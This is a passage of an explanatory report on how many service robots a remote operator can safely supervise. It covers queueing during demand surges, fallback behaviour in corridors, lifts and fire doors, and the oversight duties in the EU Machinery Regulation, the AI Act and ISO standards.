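The restocking robots show where surges could come from. Telexistence says that its software learns from a shop's past sales when to refill the shelves. Shops in the same city sell drinks at similar times and run short together on a hot day, so their robots may also be busiest together. Fifty interventions a shift would then not arrive every ten minutes. If half of them came in two busy hours, the operator would get 25 requests in 120 minutes, and at five minutes each they would need 125 minutes of help. The same operator would be busy for only about a third of the remaining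 six hours. (The split is invented, and shorter interventions would leave more room.)

The software that schedules refilling could also spread it out by sending some robots to work an hour before the rush. This would need no extra staff, but the company would have to plan across all the shops instead of optimising each one separately. The approach suits drinks better than hospital deliveries because robots can fill a shelf early but can't collect a blood sample before the nurse has taken it.

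A remote centre also exposes all the shops it serves to the same connection failure. If the connection between Manila and Tokyo failed, requests would pile up, as in the earlier network outage example. A second centre would protect against this only if its staff knew the shops and had enough free time to take on the extra robots.

### The figures that companies do not publish

The fleets described here appear to have no published figures for how long robots wait for an operator, how many alerts operators miss, or how many mistakes operators make in a shift. Fleet software could easily record the waits, because it has the time each request arrived and the time somebody claimed it. The median wait and the longest 5 per cent of waits, reported separately for the busiest hour, would be more useful to a hospital than any figure for robots per operator.

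Missed alerts take more work to count, and the company would also have to compare its records with late deliveries and complaints from the building to find failures that caused no alert. Errors are even harder to count, because an operator who sends a robot down the wrong corridor may correct it a minute later, and both actions would be logged as successful interventions. Someone would have to review a random sample of recordings, preferably someone who neither works for the company nor sets the operators' pay.

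Companies have an understandable reason to keep such figures private, since a competitor would quote the worst of them. A hospital could still ask for them in its contract, along with the number of operators on duty at each hour and the number of other customers who share them. Sharing matters because a hospital with ten reliable robots may still wait a long time for help if the operators are busy with problems at an airport.

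## Legal duties and what robots do when no operator answers

A robot that calls for help may wait several minutes for an answer, or get none if the connection fails. It has to stay safe during that time without anyone's help.

### What an operator needs to be in control

Suppose a delivery robot has stopped in front of a ward's double doors. To be in control of it, the operator needs enough information to know whether the robot is blocking the doors, which a forward-facing camera may not show, and enough time to look before somebody pushes a bed through. The operator also needs the authority to cancel the delivery, even if the ward has marked it urgent. The command to move the robot has to work over a slow connection, and the robot has to remain harmless until the command arrives.

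Any one of these can be missing while the others are in place. An operator does not have full control if they have perfect cameras but must ask a shift leader before cancelling a delivery, or if they have full authority but eleven other robots are waiting. A company can check each condition with a drill, for example by cutting a robot's connection, or by staging a blocked door during the lunchtime rush and timing how long it takes to clear.

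As a fleet grows, the first thing operators run out of is time to respond. Siwek and Świetlicka assumed that hospital robots travel 54 metres a minute, or 0.9 metres a second. If an operator were already watching and reacted within two seconds, with a network delay of one second, the robot would stop after 2.7 metres. If the operator first had to clear the average queue in the earlier example of 20 delivery robots, which took 2.5 minutes, the robot would travel 135 metres in that time. Robots therefore cannot rely on a remote operator's answer when they need to stop for a person.

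| Event | What the robot does by itself | What can wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A person steps in front of it | Stops | Choosing whether to wait or take another route |
| It loses track of its position | Stops before driving further | Matching the sensor readings to the map |
| The connection drops | Clears any lift or doorway, then parks | Deciding whether to resume the delivery |
| The fire alarm sounds | Clears any lift or doorway, then parks | Restarting, once the building allows it |
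| An instruction would drive it into somebody | Stops anyway | Sending a better instruction |

### Fallbacks in a corridor, a lift and a fire door

Indoor robots usually stop when no operator answers, but this is safe only in a suitable place. The sequences below are examples with invented times, and a building's lift and fire-safety staff would have to check them.

In a corridor with a parked bed in the way:

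1. The robot stops. If the bed moves at any later point, the robot continues and cancels its request.
2. After 20 seconds without progress, it sends a help request.
3. After two minutes without an answer, the request also goes to a second operator. If the robot's rear sensors show a clear path, it backs up to the last wide place it passed.
4. After five minutes, the software messages the ward with the robot's position, so that somebody can fetch the samples.

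The third step matters because a stationary robot takes up space. Suppose the corridor is 2.4 metres wide and the bed takes up 1 metre. A robot 0.6 metres wide that stops alongside the bed reduces the gap from 1.4 metres to 0.8 metres, which is enough for a nurse but not for another bed.

A robot that stops in the doorway of a lift is worse, because the doors cannot close and nobody can use the lift. Most of the protection has to come before the robot enters:

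1. The software checks that the connection works, that an operator is available and that there is room outside the lift on the destination floor. Otherwise the robot waits well away from the doors.
2. The robot drives in or out in one movement and stops on the threshold only for a person or an obstacle.
3. If the connection drops during the ride, the robot gets out at its floor as planned and parks nearby.
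4. If something blocks the exit, the robot backs fully into the lift so that the doors can close. The software alerts the operator and the reception desk.
5. If the lift stops between floors, the robot stays still. Passengers use the lift's own alarm, which does not depend on the robot's connection.

Many fire doors stand open in normal use and close when the alarm sounds, to hold back smoke. A robot that stops in the doorway keeps the door open.

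1. The robot enters the doorway only if there is room for it and its cart on the other side.
2. If the alarm sounds before it gets there, it stops short of the door and pulls in to the side, leaving the escape route clear.
3. If the alarm sounds while it is in the doorway, it drives on, or reverses if the far side is blocked. It still stops for people.
4. If it cannot move, the software tells security which door is blocked, and somebody pushes the robot out by hand.
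5. After the alarm, the robots stay parked until the person responsible for fire safety allows them to restart.

The fourth step needs a brake release that any staff member can find and use, because a heavy robot is hard to move by hand. A fire alarm also affects every robot at once, so a single operator could not free them all quickly.

### Limiting the fleet during a shift

A company can also prevent long waits by running fewer robots when its operators are busy. The average wait in the example with 20 delivery robots hides many longer ones. The same queueing model gives the share of requests that wait more than five minutes:

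| Robots running | Operator's utilisation | Requests that wait more than five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 4% |
| 15 | 47% | 10% |
| 20 | 62% | 19% |

Fleet software could apply this automatically. For example, it could keep docked robots at their chargers when three requests are waiting and release them when only one remains. The gap between three and one keeps the software from constantly switching back and forth. Robots already carrying something should finish their trips, because stopping them in a corridor would only create a problem there. The software can hold floor scrubbers and stock-checking robots first, since hardly anyone is waiting for them.

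If two operators share 40 robots and one goes to lunch, the other is left supervising all 40, which is more than the 31 that even the simple fan-out formula allows. The software should therefore hold back half of the fleet before the break starts, so that a queue doesn't build up.

When the connection fails, no robot should start a new trip or enter a lift. When it returns, the software can restart the robots a few at a time so that they don't all need help at once. All of these limits reduce deliveries because robots spend more time at their chargers, so the wards need to know in advance that a porter may have to carry the samples.

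### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is the law that deals most directly with remote supervision. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Some older articles give 14 January, but IBF Solutions lists the correction that moved the date. The regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, so it would normally cover a delivery robot or a commercial floor scrubber. It excludes machines designed specifically for the military or police, and many household appliances.

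The regulation defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. It calls the remote person a "supervisor", who receives information or alerts and gives limited orders through a device called the "supervisory function". The regulation calls this surveillance "non permanent", so nobody has to watch all the time.

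Where a supervisory function is relevant, it has to meet these requirements:

- The supervisor can remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and can do nothing else through this function.
- These commands work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
- The information gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
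- The machine alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a remote order. It must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk, and some machines need both. An indoor service robot works among people, so in practice it needs detection.

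These rules are strict about what the supervisor can see. A camera that shows only the side of a mattress does not give a complete view. The rules may also make it harder to redirect several robots with one instruction after a lift fails because, on a strict reading, the supervisor would have to be able to see every robot's surroundings before restarting them.

The rules apply less clearly to some of an operator's ordinary work. Under the regulation, a person who guides a machine by remote control is a "driver", not a supervisor. An operator who steers a robot round a bed might therefore briefly be its driver. The robot would then have to meet the rules for remote-controlled machinery, including stopping automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Choosing a detour is harder to classify, because it is neither steering the robot nor stopping it, starting it or moving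 it to a safe position.

The rule about an inactive supervisory function also leaves a gap, because it does not cover a working device whose operator is too busy to respond. If the connection fails, the function is presumably no longer active and the robot has to stop operating. The text does not say whether a robot that loses its connection inside a lift may first drive out, although it does require the machine's movements to take account of the risks in the area. If the connection works but the operator has twelve requests waiting, the function is still active, so the rule would not stop the robots.

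### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 14 covers human oversight. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
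- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The developer can build these oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the company using it to carry out. Article 26 also requires that company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

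A company could train its operators thoroughly about over-reliance and still give them so many robots that they approve everything because they have no time to apply the training.

The AI Act's duties would have applied directly to many robots, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed this. The European Union explains in the recitals that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, so AI in machinery should follow the machinery rules. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must now add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements for high-risk systems, including those on oversight. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

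The new requirements will cover high-risk AI that is a machine or a safety component of one. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that affects safety. Most delivery robots depend on similar systems. Software that only decides the order of deliveries probably would not count, because a failure would delay them without injuring anyone. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, cautions that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

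From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, a delivery robot will therefore have to meet the remote supervision rules, but its manufacturer may have no specific duty on over-reliance. Advice from before the amendment can be misleading on this point. For example, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) discuss the draft Commission guidelines of May, published two months before the change, on high-risk AI in machines and robots.

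Some service robots could still fall directly under Article 14 because of their use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics and employment among these uses. The rules for them apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly.

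A patrol robot that identifies people by their faces is the clearest case. Except in some law-enforcement and border uses, Article 14 does not allow the company to act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the robot reports a banned visitor at three in the morning and only one operator is on duty, that operator could not lawfully act on the match without a second person's confirmation.

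The employment category could also cover the software that manages the operators. A company that used a scoring method like the one by Genua and colleagues to allocate its employees' work might be running a high-risk AI system, even if its robots were not high-risk.

### Standards for service robots

Technical standards turn general duties like these into requirements that a laboratory can test. The main standard for service robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its first edition, published in 2014, covers personal care robots. ISO's website lists the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to a 2026 edition, so a buyer should check which edition a robot's certificate names.

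ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), an earlier draft of the second edition, covers personal and professional service robots. It excludes medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. It also leaves many cleaning robots and driverless industrial trucks to other standards, so a hospital with a mixed fleet may have to follow several.

The draft has new clauses on robots that use lifts, with an annex of example safety tests for boarding a lift. It also has clauses on moving a robot in an emergency, controlling several robots from one device, and mental stress, all of which are relevant to a remotely supervised fleet. The table of contents has no heading for the number of robots per operator or for response times, but a company would need to read the clauses to know whether they limit either.

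Intertek, a testing company, also names UL 3300 as a North American requirement for service robots. Its summary of current safety topics includes navigation, collision avoidance and human factors, but does not mention remote operators.

### Whether the law should set a limit

Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation's rules for supervising mobile machines set a maximum number of robots per operator, a response time for the operator or a workload test. The Machinery Regulation's general ergonomic requirements, carried over from the older directive, do oblige manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and psychological stress, for example by avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. But this is a principle, and a company could claim to follow it whether each operator supervised ten robots or fifty. The "specified time" for remote-controlled machines limits how long a signal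 can be missing, not how long an operator can take to respond, and the regulation does not set its length.

The best argument for a fixed limit is that an inspector can check it easily by counting robots. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise their own over-reliance, and that testing for either will be complex. A limit would also protect operators, who can rarely refuse more robots, and customers, who cannot see how long the queue is. Companies that staffed their control rooms generously would no longer lose contracts to competitors with too few operators.

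A single legal limit on the number of robots per operator would be too strict for some fleets and too loose for others. Suppose the law required operators to reach 95 per cent of robots within five minutes. In the queueing example, one operator could then supervise ten robots if each request took 2 minutes, but only seven if it took 2.5. The operator could supervise far more if each robot needed help once a day instead of once an hour. The laboratory experiments do not come close to supporting a single limit for indoor robots.

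A response-time limit adapts to these differences, but companies can meet it without improving supervision. An operator can claim a request within seconds and then leave it open, so the measured time should end only when the robot is no longer in anybody's way. A company could also program its robots to ask for help less often, which would improve its response times but leave more failures unnoticed.

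Leaving the matter to risk assessment lets each company account for its own building and robots. The weakness is that the manufacturer assesses the machine before selling it, while the company running the fleet decides later how many robots each operator supervises. Existing law offers ways to close this gap. Under Article 14, a developer can specify measures for the company using the system, and these could include the largest number of robots per operator that the developer has tested. The Machinery Regulation also lets national governments add rules to protect people while machines are in use, as long as the rules do not lead to changes in the machine that conflict with the regulation.

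The case for a legal limit is strongest where a stopped robot endangers or obstructs people. A rule could require a company to show, in a drill during its busiest hour, that someone clears a blocked lift or fire door within a set time. The company could then decide how many robots its operators can supervise while meeting that requirement. The contract with the customer is probably enough for a robot parked in a bay with an empty cart.
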